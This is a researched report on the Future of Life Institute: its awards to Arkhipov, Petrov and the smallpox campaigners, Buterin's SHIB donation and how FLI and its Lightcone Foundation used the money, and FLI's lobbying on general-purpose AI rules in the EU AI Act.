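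Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the incident happened after B-59 had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research centre that publishes declassified documents, gives his account. Savitsky thought the planes were attacking, ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

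Ketov was not on board, and none of the men who later described Savitsky's order, including Orlov, saw what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov on the tower. Savitsky died without leaving a public account. Arkhipov was the only surviving witness in 1997, and he avoided the subject. He said that a commander in that position could have instinctively dived and treated the shooting as an attack, but that after a few moments "it became clear" that the plane was firing past them. He didn't mention his own part, and he complained that the journalist who had broken the story wanted to disgrace the Soviet armed forces.

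The written record doesn't settle the matter. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 doesn't mention an incident on B-59. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that the commanders were hiding it. That is plausible, since a captain who had nearly started a nuclear war would have embarrassed all of them, but the report would read the same if nothing much had happened. The historian Sergey Radchenko pointed out in 2024 that the case for Arkhipov's role rests on oral testimony, and that documents the Russian defence ministry declassified in 2022 do not mention it.

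The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2017* (2017) gives a simpler account, in which Arkhipov "single-handedly prevented nuclear war" by using a power of veto. In popular versions, three officers had to agree to a launch and only Arkhipov refused. But Orlov described a consultation after which Savitsky made up his own mind, and in Ketov's version there was no vote, and a blocked stairway helped prevent a launch.

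Even if Savitsky would have fired, a world war was several steps away. Suppose there was a 30% chance that he would have fired without Arkhipov there, a 50% chance that the United States would then have used nuclear weapons, and a 50% chance that the fighting would then have grown into an all-out war. Arkhipov's presence would have lowered the chance of such a war by 7.5 percentage points. If the war would have killed 400 million people, that equals an expected 30 million lives saved. These numbers are invented, but they show that Arkhipov could easily deserve the prize even if there would probably have been no war had he not been aboard.

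### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive. The false alarm came at a bad time, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing nearly 300 people.

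The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2018* (2018) describes what Petrov did next. Checks showed that the satellite was working properly, so under the procedures he should have reported an attack. Instead, before he could be sure, he told his commanders it was a false alarm. He thought the Americans were unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and he later called his decision a fifty-fifty guess. No missiles came, and investigators found that sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had caused the satellite's false alarm.

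Most of the details come from Petrov's own interviews. But his superior, General Yuri Votintsev, confirmed the false alarm in the 1990s, so the basic event is better established than the one on B-59.

People dispute what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. He could not launch anything himself. Russia's mission to the UN argued in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to fire would have needed confirmation from several sources, including ground radar. The Russian government had an interest in making its system look safe, but it was right that the radars would have shown nothing. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought the danger was serious because the whole Soviet system was expecting an attack and prepared to retaliate very quickly.

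Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that anyone else on shift would have reported the alarm up the chain of command. He said his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. If he was right, he changed what headquarters heard that night. No document can show whether he also changed what headquarters did, because that depends on how a few officials would have responded in the next quarter of an hour.

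### Who ended smallpox?

People eradicated smallpox. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and experts certified two years later that the disease was gone. It is hard to work out how much credit any one person deserves.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2020* (2020), Zhdanov, then the Soviet deputy health minister, told the World Health Assembly in 1958 that a united effort could eradicate smallpox within ten years. He also persuaded his government to donate 25 million doses of vaccine. The Assembly adopted the goal in 1959. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) had proposed eradication in 1953 and the Assembly had turned him down, but Zhdanov persuaded governments on both sides of the Cold War to try.

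Foege, an American doctor, found a way to stop smallpox outbreaks with far less vaccine. If each patient infects five others, mass vaccination has to protect about 80% of a population before an outbreak shrinks. In Nigeria in late 1966, Foege didn't have enough vaccine for that, so his teams looked for patients and vaccinated the people around them, leaving the virus nobody to infect. This "ring vaccination" suited smallpox because the rash made patients easy to find and the vaccine could still protect someone for a few days after exposure.

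Axios' *The doctors who saved millions of lives by helping eradicate smallpox* (2020) called Zhdanov and Foege "the key figures" behind eradication. Many historians would first name Donald Henderson, who ran the WHO campaign from 1967. Other scientists developed a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a forked needle that used less vaccine per person. In India, more than 100,000 health workers searched house to house for cases. Without any one of these groups, smallpox might have lasted years longer.

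FLI cites a UNICEF estimate that eradication had saved close to 200 million lives by 2020. That is nearly 5 million a year since 1979, whereas smallpox killed about 2 million people in 1967. Population growth could explain some of the difference, but the estimate is also right only if countries would have made little further progress against the disease on their own.

Dividing the 200 million among the campaigners is harder still. If eradication needed both Zhdanov's speech and Foege's method, each man could claim all 200 million lives, and their claims would add up to twice the number of people the campaign saved. It makes more sense to estimate how much sooner smallpox ended because of each man. If Zhdanov brought eradication forward by five years, at 2 million deaths a year, he saved about 10 million people, a twentieth of the headline figure.

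### Paying people for what did not happen

A prize for preventing catastrophe is based on a guess about what would have happened without the winner. That guess can go wrong in different ways, depending on what the winner did.

When one person refuses to do something, the result follows directly from the refusal, but there may be few witnesses and little on paper, especially in a secretive navy. A long campaign leaves plenty of records and a result that anyone can check, but so many people take part that it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributed. Meselson's award has this problem too, because President Nixon and British diplomats also helped bring about the ban on biological weapons.

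Most scientific discoveries would eventually have been made by somebody else. Farman and two colleagues reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, using instruments on the ground. An American satellite had recorded the same low readings, and scientists confirmed the hole from its data the next year. Farman's team may therefore have brought the discovery forward by only a year or so. That still mattered, because in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals responsible.

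The 2024 winners don't fit any of these cases, because nobody knows yet whether there was a catastrophe to avert. The Future of Life Institute honoured them for ideas it hopes will help. Its *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024) credits Moor with defining the field of computer ethics, Friedman with a method for building human values into technology, and Omohundro with early work on AI safety.

### What FLI's choices suggest

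FLI has mostly honoured people who did what it tries to do. Meselson campaigned against a class of weapons, the nuclear winter scientists warned the public about a danger, and the 2023 winners made frightening films. Zhdanov got rival superpowers to cooperate. FLI naturally admires such people, so the list isn't independent evidence that its methods work.

FLI also tends to choose disasters that came close enough to make a good story. In the 1960s American engineers fitted nuclear weapons with coded locks so that nobody could set them off without permission. If those locks ever stopped an unauthorised launch, there may be no story to tell about it. FLI has never given the award for that sort of work.

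FLI has said that Arkhipov and Petrov saved the world "by trusting their gut instincts", which undersells them. Petrov had a reason for doubting the warning, and in Ketov's account Arkhipov looked at what the Americans were doing and understood it. At the 2018 ceremony, the mathematician Hannah Fry used Petrov's story to argue that people should sometimes stay involved in automated decisions. B-59 supports that argument less well, because the danger there came from an exhausted human.

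Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty, drew a different lesson from the same events, saying in 2018 that humanity could not go on "relying on luck and heroes". She had already used Arkhipov's award to urge every country to join the treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute (2017). If she is right, the first two awards are best understood as warnings about the system that put Arkhipov and Petrov in those positions.

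### Did the award make them famous?

No survey seems to have measured how many people had heard of the winners before and after their awards, so any effect on public knowledge is unknown. Arkhipov and Petrov were already fairly well known. In October 2002 *Papers*, a Lawrence Journal-World report on a conference in Havana, quoted the National Security Archive's director as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". American public television broadcast two programmes on the submarines in 2012, according to the National Security Archive (2012), and a reviewer called one of them "overheated". Petrov had received prizes in Germany and been the subject of a documentary before FLI honoured him. FLI credits a few journalists with uncovering both stories.

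The award brought new coverage, at least at first. FLI's call for nominations lists four outlets that reported on Arkhipov's award, three for Petrov's and one for Meselson's. For the smallpox award, FLI recruited Bill Gates, Anthony Fauci and the Nobel laureate Jennifer Doudna, who discussed vaccines at the online ceremony, as the Innovative Genomics Institute reported. *Remembering William Foege*, a notice of Foege's death on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions his award, but readers there were more likely than most to know about it already.

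Zhdanov probably gained the most recognition from the award. He had died in 1987, and few people outside his field knew his name, although the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill had called him perhaps the best person who ever lived. Foege, by contrast, had run the US Centers for Disease Control and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. Zhdanov's wife had written a book about his life under a pseudonym, changing many of the names, and FLI's staff translated it into English.

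## How did a joke cryptocurrency make the institute rich, and where did the money go?

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave FLI cryptocurrency with a paper value of $665.8 million. FLI's income the year before had been $482,479. It probably sold the tokens for more than $500 million, moved much of the money to a foundation that its own founders run, and has paid for most of its work from the gift since. FLI reported no salaries in 2020, but in 2025 it spent $46 million. By then it was spending heavily on public campaigns, and in March 2026 Buterin publicly objected to its direction.

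### An unwanted fortune

Ethereum keeps a public record of who owns what, and anyone can create a new token on it. Shiba Inu, or SHIB, began in 2020 as an imitation of Dogecoin, an older joke currency named after the same breed of dog. Its anonymous makers created a quadrillion tokens and sent about half of them to Buterin without asking. He could not have refused them, because Ethereum transfers don't need the recipient's approval.

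The makers described this as a partial "burn", according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Burning tokens means putting them permanently out of use, so the makers were betting that Buterin would never sell. An account on the website of the exchange MEXC gives a more commercial motive, that they could advertise SHIB as the coin half owned by Ethereum's founder.

In the spring of 2021 amateur traders rushed into joke currencies, and Buterin's 505 trillion SHIB reached a paper value of over $13 billion. He expected the bubble to burst and hurried to sell. The private key that controls an Ethereum wallet is a number of up to 78 digits, and he had protected his by splitting it into two numbers that had to be added together. One was on paper in his backpack and the other was in a closet in Canada, so he phoned his stepmother and asked her to read it out.

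He sold what he could for ether, Ethereum's main currency, and gave about $50 million to GiveWell, which has confirmed it as a one-off donation. MIRI received 1,050 ether, worth about $4 million at the same price. He also sent SHIB with a paper value of about $1 billion to CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India, which was then in its worst wave of infections.

That left him with roughly 455 trillion tokens. A few days later he destroyed 90% of them by sending them to an address nobody can open. He said he didn't want to hold that kind of power. He promised the remaining 10% to a charity that worked to prevent large-scale loss of life but had a longer-term outlook than CryptoRelief. That charity appears to have been FLI.

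If FLI received all of that last tenth, its $665.8 million works out at about $15 per million tokens, compared with about $26 at the $13 billion valuation. So the figure newspapers later quoted for the gift already reflected a steep fall in the price.

### Why a billion dollars of SHIB is not a billion dollars

A holding's paper value is the latest market price multiplied by the number of tokens. This is accurate for someone with a few hundred dollars' worth to sell, but a holder with a large share of the supply will push the price down with every sale.

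In 2021 much of SHIB trading took place on automated exchanges such as Uniswap, where people trade against a pool of two currencies instead of with each other. Many of these pools follow the constant-product rule. Ignoring fees, the amount of one currency in the pool multiplied by the amount of the other must be the same before and after a trade.

Suppose a pool holds $100 million and 100 million tokens, so each token costs $1. Someone sells it a billion tokens, worth $1 billion on paper, which brings the pool to 1,100 million tokens. To keep the product of dollars and tokens the same, the pool must then hold 100 × 100 ÷ 1,100 million dollars, or about $9.1 million. The seller therefore gets about $90.9 million, 9% of the paper value, and the token price drops from $1 to less than a cent.

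More generally, if the pool holds D dollars and somebody sells tokens with a paper value of S dollars, then

cash received = D × S ÷ (D + S)

| Paper value of tokens sold | Cash received | Share of paper value |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $9.1 million | 91% |
| $100 million | $50 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | $90.9 million | 9% |
| $13 billion | $99.2 million | 0.8% |

The seller can never take out more than the $100 million that the pool started with. Buterin seems to have reasoned similarly. He assumed that FLI would manage to sell only $10–25 million worth of its SHIB, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, a report on his later criticism. That would be about right if FLI had sold everything at once into a pool that held about $25 million in dollars.

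A patient seller can raise far more. Suppose the owner of the billion tokens sells 10 million, waits for buyers to bring the price back to $1, and repeats this 100 times. Each sale brings in $9.1 million, so the total is $909 million, ten times as much as from selling all the tokens at once. This works only if other people keep bringing in new money, and in 2021 they did. Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, listed SHIB in May, which opened the market to millions of traders who had never used an automated pool. The price fell over the summer and then rose roughly tenfold in October. Buterin may also have helped by destroying 410 trillion of his tokens, since buyers no longer had to worry that he would sell them.

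SHIB has no earnings, so FLI's money came from the traders who bought its tokens. Those who resold them in October made large profits, but many who bought then lost most of what they paid.

### How much did FLI actually get?

FLI's tax filings, summarised on ProPublica's *Future of Life Institute* page, show contributions of $670.5 million for 2021. If $665.8 million of that was Buterin's gift, everyone else gave about $4.7 million. FLI also reported a loss of $123.6 million on assets it sold. When a charity sells a donated asset for less than it was worth on the day of the gift, the difference counts as a loss. Subtracting the loss from the gift leaves about $542 million, or 81% of the gift's value when it was donated.

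FLI started 2021 with $2.4 million, spent $16.1 million during the year and finished with net assets of $537.1 million.

Some of those assets may have been cryptocurrency that FLI had not yet sold, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply in 2022. FLI's investments lost $150.8 million that year, according to a financial statement it submitted to the German parliament's lobbying register. The loss was 28% of what FLI had at the start of the year, while the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 19%, so at least part of the portfolio was probably in something riskier than ordinary shares. At worst, if the whole loss came from unsold SHIB, the gift brought in about $391 million. If FLI had sold nearly all of its SHIB by the end of 2021, the gift brought in about $542 million, and FLI then lost some of the proceeds on other investments.

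Buterin has put the amount at around $500 million. Some reports took this as the total that FLI and CryptoRelief raised together, while Bitcoinist attributes it all to FLI. Bitcoinist's reading fits the filings much better. FLI had more than $500 million at the end of 2021 and gave away $372.7 million in 2022, which it could hardly have done if it had received only half of Buterin's figure.

### The $25 million programme

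In July 2021, FLI announced a $25 million grants programme covering existential risk in general. The programme was about three and a half times the size of FLI's first round of AI safety grants. The same gift also funded FLI's nuclear war research grants from 2023.

The programme began with AI safety fellowships that FLI named after Buterin. A PhD fellow received tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year at an American, British or Canadian university, and another $10,000 a year for expenses such as travel and computing. Postdoctoral fellows in those countries received $80,000 a year. Applicants had to explain how their research would reduce existential risk from AI. A PhD fellow could cost $250,000 over five years before tuition, so the whole $25 million would have paid for fewer than 100.

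Fellowships are less prone to the relabelling that had worried Open Philanthropy about the 2015 round, because a student who spends five years on AI safety is likely to end up as a specialist in it. Stephen Casper, for example, held one of the fellowships at MIT and became a prominent critic of the methods companies use to control their models' behaviour. But students who could write a convincing application about existential risk in 2021 were often already committed to the subject. Some would have found another way to work on it, especially as Open Philanthropy was offering similar fellowships.

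FLI later added fellowships for PhD students who work on AI governance between the United States and China. Kindora, a website for fundraisers, lists other grants on its *Future of Life Institute* page, including $365,000 for a collaboration with Russell's centre at Berkeley.

### Where the rest of the money went

FLI moved most of the money out of its accounts in 2022, when it made $372.7 million in grants. Two of those grants went to new organisations that FLI had set up.

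The larger one, of $162.6 million, established the Lightcone Foundation in Nevada. In its first year Lightcone had no employees, and its board consisted of four of FLI's five founders, all but Krakovna, according to tax data republished by Siviq. Tegmark was president and Chita-Tegmark was treasurer, and the foundation disclosed a family relationship between them. It counted one of the four directors as independent. About $112.6 million arrived as shares and other publicly traded securities, which suggests that FLI had already invested much of what it got for the SHIB.

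Under American law, Lightcone is a supporting organisation, a charity whose purpose is to fund another charity. A private foundation must pay out about 5% of its assets every year, but this kind of supporting organisation does not have to, so Lightcone can keep the money for as long as its directors like.

The charity it formally supports is the Future of Life Foundation, which received FLI's other large grant, of $25.0 million. Aguirre was the Foundation's president. The Foundation exists to develop and support new institutions that steer technology away from large-scale risks, and it spent nothing in 2022, according to Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*. Roughly speaking, the Institute campaigns and funds research, while the Foundation helps to start other organisations.

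The two grants add up to $187.6 million, which leaves about $185 million of the 2022 grants to account for. FLI's statement for the year gives only the total. Kindora's list has no other grant close to that size, but the list is unreliable, since it dates the $162.6 million grant to 2025. American charities must name in their full tax returns every organisation to which they give more than $5,000, so it is more likely that Kindora left something out than that FLI kept it secret.

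Some of the money went into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which had also handled Musk's gift in 2015. Lightcone put in $10 million in 2022, its only grant that year, and stated that it "closely advises and monitors" how the fund distributes the money. FLI also gave the community foundation $10 million for work supporting FLI's mission. The grant must date from 2021 or 2022, because FLI's grants in 2023 and 2024 totaled less than $10 million a year. According to Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*, Lightcone has since given the community foundation another $10.8 million.

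This arrangement makes the money harder to follow, because the community foundation publishes its grants but does not have to reveal which donor's account paid for each one.

Lightcone also sends money back to FLI. It gave $4.25 million in 2023 and $21.05 million in 2024, which explains why FLI's own income figures are lower than those in its tax filings. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* profile reports FLI's claim that its income in 2023 was $624,714, nearly all of it from one person. FLI's tax filing for that year shows contributions of $4,874,714, exactly $4.25 million more. For 2024, an earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page put donations from individual and new donors at $85,000, while the tax filing shows $21.1 million in contributions. FLI treats money from Lightcone as its own savings, which is reasonable because the money originally came from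 FLI. But adding up FLI's contributions since 2021 counts about $25 million of Buterin's money twice.

FLI's balance sheet is misleading for the same reason. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of $5.1 million, less than it spends in four months. Lightcone had $174.4 million. That was more than it held at the end of 2022, even though it had since given away $46 million and received only about $6.5 million more from FLI. Its investments must have gained roughly $65 million in two years.

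### A project of Tegmark's

FLI's smaller grants include three, worth $8.3 million in total, to the Improve the News Foundation, which Tegmark started. It runs a website that compares how different outlets report the same story. Lightcone has given the foundation another $8.0 million.

By comparison, the grants on Kindora's list that went directly to outside organisations, rather than through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, total about $5.5 million. The largest was $1.5 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. FLI also gave about $1.3 million to a biodiversity conservation project and $155,000 to The Future Society, a think tank, for AI governance, including $120,000 for advocacy on the EU's AI law.

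FLI has good reasons to care about news. Democracies will struggle to agree on rules for AI if their citizens can't agree on what is happening, and Buterin says FLI originally told him it would work on this problem. But a grant to a director's own project needs more scrutiny than a grant to a stranger. The people at Lightcone who could have provided that scrutiny were Tegmark, his wife and two of his oldest collaborators.

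### From volunteers to a payroll

The table combines FLI's tax filings, its *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024, and the current version of its *Finances* page. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Contributions | Total spending | Grants | FLI's own work and running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 10.1 |
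| 2025 | Not listed | 46.2 | 26.7 | 19.5 |

The last column gives the best idea of FLI's growth because it leaves out money that FLI passed on to others, including its own foundations. That figure tripled in three years. In 2020, FLI spent less than half a million dollars in total.

Some of the founders began to take salaries. FLI reported no pay from 2014 to 2020, so anyone who worked for it was presumably on contract. In 2021 it paid about $190,000 in salaries, including $62,118 to Aguirre. The next year it paid $2.1 million, including $466,421 to Tegmark and $391,144 to Aguirre. Payroll costs reached $3.6 million in 2024 and $5.0 million in 2025. Since 2023 a related organisation has paid Tegmark instead of FLI. Tallinn and Krakovna have never taken any pay.

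FLI's spending on marketing and communication grew even faster, from just under $1 million in 2023 to $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025, when it exceeded spending on staff.

Lightcone's $174.4 million would last less than four years if it had to cover $46 million a year and earned nothing on its investments. How long FLI can continue at this rate depends on investment returns and on how much of the $185 million remains.

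FLI argues that the money makes it independent. It refuses donations from big technology companies and from any company trying to build AGI, and it names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. It takes no money from governments either. Few AI policy organisations can afford to refuse all of these. But a charity with an endowment has less need to persuade others that its work is worth funding, and FLI raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024.

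### The Swedish newspaper

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo, which investigates the far right, reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Expo had a letter, signed by Tegmark, in which FLI said it intended to make the grant. In its headline the magazine called the recipient a "pro-nazi group" and described FLI as funded by Elon Musk, although Buterin had by then given far more.

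FLI replied that it had never paid the money. According to Tegmark, FLI learned about the newspaper's positions only during its due diligence, a few months after making the offer, and cancelled the grant immediately. FLI condemned Nazism and racism, and preferred to describe the episode as a grant proposal it had rejected.

That description is generous, because FLI sent a signed offer before checking who the recipient was. The check would not have taken long, since Nya Dagbladet published its views online every day and Tegmark, who grew up in Stockholm, reads Swedish. His brother, a journalist, had also written for the newspaper. FLI denied that any of Tegmark's relatives stood to gain from the grant, and nobody has produced evidence that they did. But the connection makes it harder to understand how FLI could have known so little about the newspaper when it made the offer.

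Nobody has shown that Tegmark or FLI sympathised with Nya Dagbladet's politics, and the sum was tiny compared with the $372.7 million that FLI gave away in 2022. Carelessness is the more plausible explanation. FLI had been a volunteer group two years earlier, and it was now giving away money faster than it was building procedures to check where the money went. Due diligence did stop the payment, but FLI carried it out after it had offered the grant, rather than before, as is usual.

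FLI's board now has a conflict-of-interest policy, which it has posted on its website. The affair became public two months before the pause letter, and journalists looking into the letter's publisher could easily find it.

### Buterin's objection

Buterin recalled on X in March 2026 that the plan FLI showed him in 2021 dealt with biological and nuclear risks as well as AI. It also included "pro-peace and pro-epistemics" work, where "pro-epistemics" means helping people find out what is true when others are trying to deceive them. He complained that FLI had since turned to large-scale political and cultural advocacy about AI, which he hadn't thought he was supporting. Bitcoinist's headline described him as warning of an "authoritarian" push.

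The spending figures partly support what he says. FLI's publicity budget has grown sixfold since 2023, more than half its staff work on policy, and by the time he wrote, it was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. But its grants have followed the original plan more closely than he implies. The $16.3 million for Improve the News was for the sort of work he calls pro-epistemics, and FLI also funded research on nuclear war. It has done least in biology. The only biological grants on Kindora's list are for conserving species, which has little to do with engineered pandemics, although FLI may have paid for other work through the donor-advised fund.

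AI also changed after Buterin made his gift in 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT came out. FLI believed advanced AI might cause human extinction, so when companies raced to build it, FLI had a good reason to move money towards AI and away from the rest of its plan. Buterin and FLI mainly disagree about whether lobbying and advertising are the best way to work on the problem. Buterin's 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" had argued for speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and had warned against solutions that put a small group in control of AI. From that point of view, a campaign to give governments power over who may build AI could itself be dangerous. FLI thinks defences will not be ready in time unless governments stop the most dangerous work first.

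Buterin cannot enforce his preference. FLI describes his gift as unconditional and says that its largest donor has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making". He could have attached conditions in 2021 or handed the tokens over in stages, but he had less reason to because he expected the gift to be worth $10–25 million. FLI would have spent that within a few years and then had to persuade him to give more.

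## How did general-purpose AI get into the EU AI Act, and what part did the institute play?

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for. The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for it. The final law, from 2024, has a chapter of them, with the heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. FLI was asking for such rules more than a year before ChatGPT came out and probably helped put them on the agenda. It had much less control over their content, and the final rules are weaker than the ones it wanted.

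The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each write their own version. Negotiators from all three then settle on a text in private meetings called trilogues.

### Why a language model slipped through

The Commission wanted to regulate each AI system according to what it was for. It proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and listing others as high-risk, including some in hiring, education and policing. Companies could sell most other systems with few or no restrictions. The approach came from product safety law, which assumes that a manufacturer knows what its product is for and can test it for that purpose.

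The developer of a large language model sells a program that produces text, and customers turn it into a translator, a tutor or a customer service agent. Under the draft act, the developer had no duties as long as it did not name a high-risk use. The Mozilla Foundation, which promotes an open internet, called this a major loophole. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, wrote that later attempts to close it were like fitting a square peg into a round hole.

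Suppose a recruitment agency with ten employees pays an American company for access to a language model and uses it to rank job applicants, a use that was on the high-risk list. Because the agency had turned a general model into a hiring tool, it would most likely count as the tool's provider. It would then have to manage the tool's risks, make sure the training data were suitable, write technical documentation, keep logs, arrange human oversight, and show that the tool was accurate and secure, while the American company would have none of these duties.

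The agency could do some of this, such as having an employee check the rankings. But it could not examine training data it didn't have. If the model ranked women below equally qualified men, the agency could stop using it or complain to the supplier, but it could not retrain the model.

### What FLI proposed

FLI made its first move in 2020, before there was a draft of the Act. Its *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* urged the Commission to prepare for future AI as well as existing AI. The more than 120 signatories, including Bengio and Russell, also asked the Commission to resist companies that wanted weaker rules, but they did not propose any particular rule.

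ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, responded with *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* (2020), which accused FLI of posing as a friend of AI while working against it. The accusation was exaggerated, since the signatories supported regulation only "in high-risk application areas", which the Commission was already planning.

FLI became more specific once it had a draft to criticise, and published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) that August. One of the paper's examples was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that often wrote about bombs and murder when a prompt mentioned Muslims. FLI wanted developers to assess all of a system's intended uses and any foreseeable misuse. *Literature note on Future of Life*, a commentary on the paper, describes another proposal, which would let a new European AI board change the law on its own authority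 to keep the law up to date with the technology. The commentator thought this gave the board too much power, and Members of Parliament were never likely to let a board rewrite a law they had passed.

On 21 March 2022 Tegmark spoke by video link at a hearing of two parliamentary committees. Science Business quoted his answer on whether the draft was future-proof: "I think my answer is clear: no." According to the *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), he mainly wanted general-purpose systems to meet Article 15, the draft's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

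Other speakers agreed with him. Catelijne Muller, president of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, compared general-purpose systems to chemicals, whose makers have responsibilities even when they don't know how customers will use them. Russell argued that it made sense to test a system once, at the large company that sold it, rather than at each of the smaller European firms that built on it. Russell sat on FLI's advisory board, but Muller did not. ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act* shows that she also raised the exclusion of general-purpose AI.

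Two months later, FLI gave legislators draft articles that they could copy into the law. In the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), developers of general-purpose systems would have to:

- meet Article 15 in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible;
- assess foreseeable misuse, and keep checking for new risks;
- give customers safety information;
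- register each system in an EU database;
- get an outside body to assess it before they sold it.

The paper's examples of harm are bias, extremist content, leaked personal data and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. It does not mention human extinction. Its main argument, which FLI credited to ALLAI, is economic: European small businesses would otherwise carry the legal burden for products made by large American and Chinese companies. This argument suited EU legislators, who could accept it without having any view on superintelligence.

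### Three people in Brussels

FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, as the negotiations were starting, and later paid for it largely out of Buterin's gift. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, ran European policy, and Risto Uuk did much of the research on the Act. The team had three people, according to a 2022 Politico report relayed by NEWS.am.

The team also worked on the Act's rules on manipulation. The Commission had proposed to ban AI that manipulates people by "subliminal" methods, and Brakel thought this wording would leave loopholes. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, pushed for a broader ban. The ban in the final law also covers techniques that are deliberately manipulative or deceptive.

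According to the Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* page, FLI declared spending €446,619 on EU lobbying in 2024, by which time the main negotiations had ended. This includes salaries and fees for the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. The technology industry was spending about €113 million a year on EU lobbying in 2023, roughly 250 times as much.

FLI also runs a public website, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, with the full searchable text of the law, summaries, and a tool that helps companies work out which duties apply to them. Uuk started a newsletter that follows the law's progress. Most of this is reference material, so people who never read FLI's position papers use it. The website and newsletter probably also made FLI's staff useful to officials and journalists who needed to know which draft was current.

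### From exemption to obligation

The Council brought general-purpose AI into the text, but at first only to exempt it. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, proposed a new Article 52a confirming that selling a general-purpose system did not in itself bring a developer under the law. Shrishak and Uuk (2022), in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, complained that the article did not address the harm such systems could cause. Kris Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, so FLI already had an ally among groups that care more about present-day rights than extinction.

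France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the approach. Under its May draft, a developer would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might use its system for a high-risk purpose. The Council's final position, adopted on 6 December under the Czech presidency, kept this principle but left the Commission to decide later how the requirements would apply. It also exempted developers who ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. The American company in the example could therefore have ruled out recruitment and all other high-risk uses, leaving the agency responsible for everything again.

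OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, six days before the Council adopted its position, so national governments agreed to regulate general-purpose AI before most of their citizens had heard of it.

Parliament was still working on its version in March 2023, when Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who jointly led that work, proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they wrote complex text without human oversight. The German conservative Axel Voss objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all", according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. In April, partly in response to FLI's pause letter, 12 members of Parliament promised rules for very powerful AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023).

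Parliament adopted its position in June by 499 votes to 28. It had dropped the high-risk label and written separate duties for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt them. Developers would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to tell people that the output was machine-made, and summarise the copyrighted material used in training.

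### The case against

Companies argued that the danger lies in how people use a model. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The same model may write birthday greetings for one customer and rank job applicants for another, and its developer can't test for thousands of uses it doesn't know about. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), from a group of trade associations, asked legislators to keep requirements to the minimum necessary.

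This is a good argument against applying the whole high-risk list to every model, because a developer can't check whether its training data suit a hiring tool that doesn't exist yet. The argument works less well against duties that are the same for every use. A model that leaks personal data may do so in any product that uses it. If a hundred firms build on that model, one test by the developer is cheaper than a hundred by customers who can't see inside it.

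In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face and several other organisations supported the Act in general but asked for changes to Parliament's text to help open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. The text would have required foundation model developers to run a quality management system and keep documents for ten years, which is easier for a company than for a group of volunteers. Somebody who gives a model away also has no contract with the people who download it and may not know who they are. This also worries advocates of regulation, because nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

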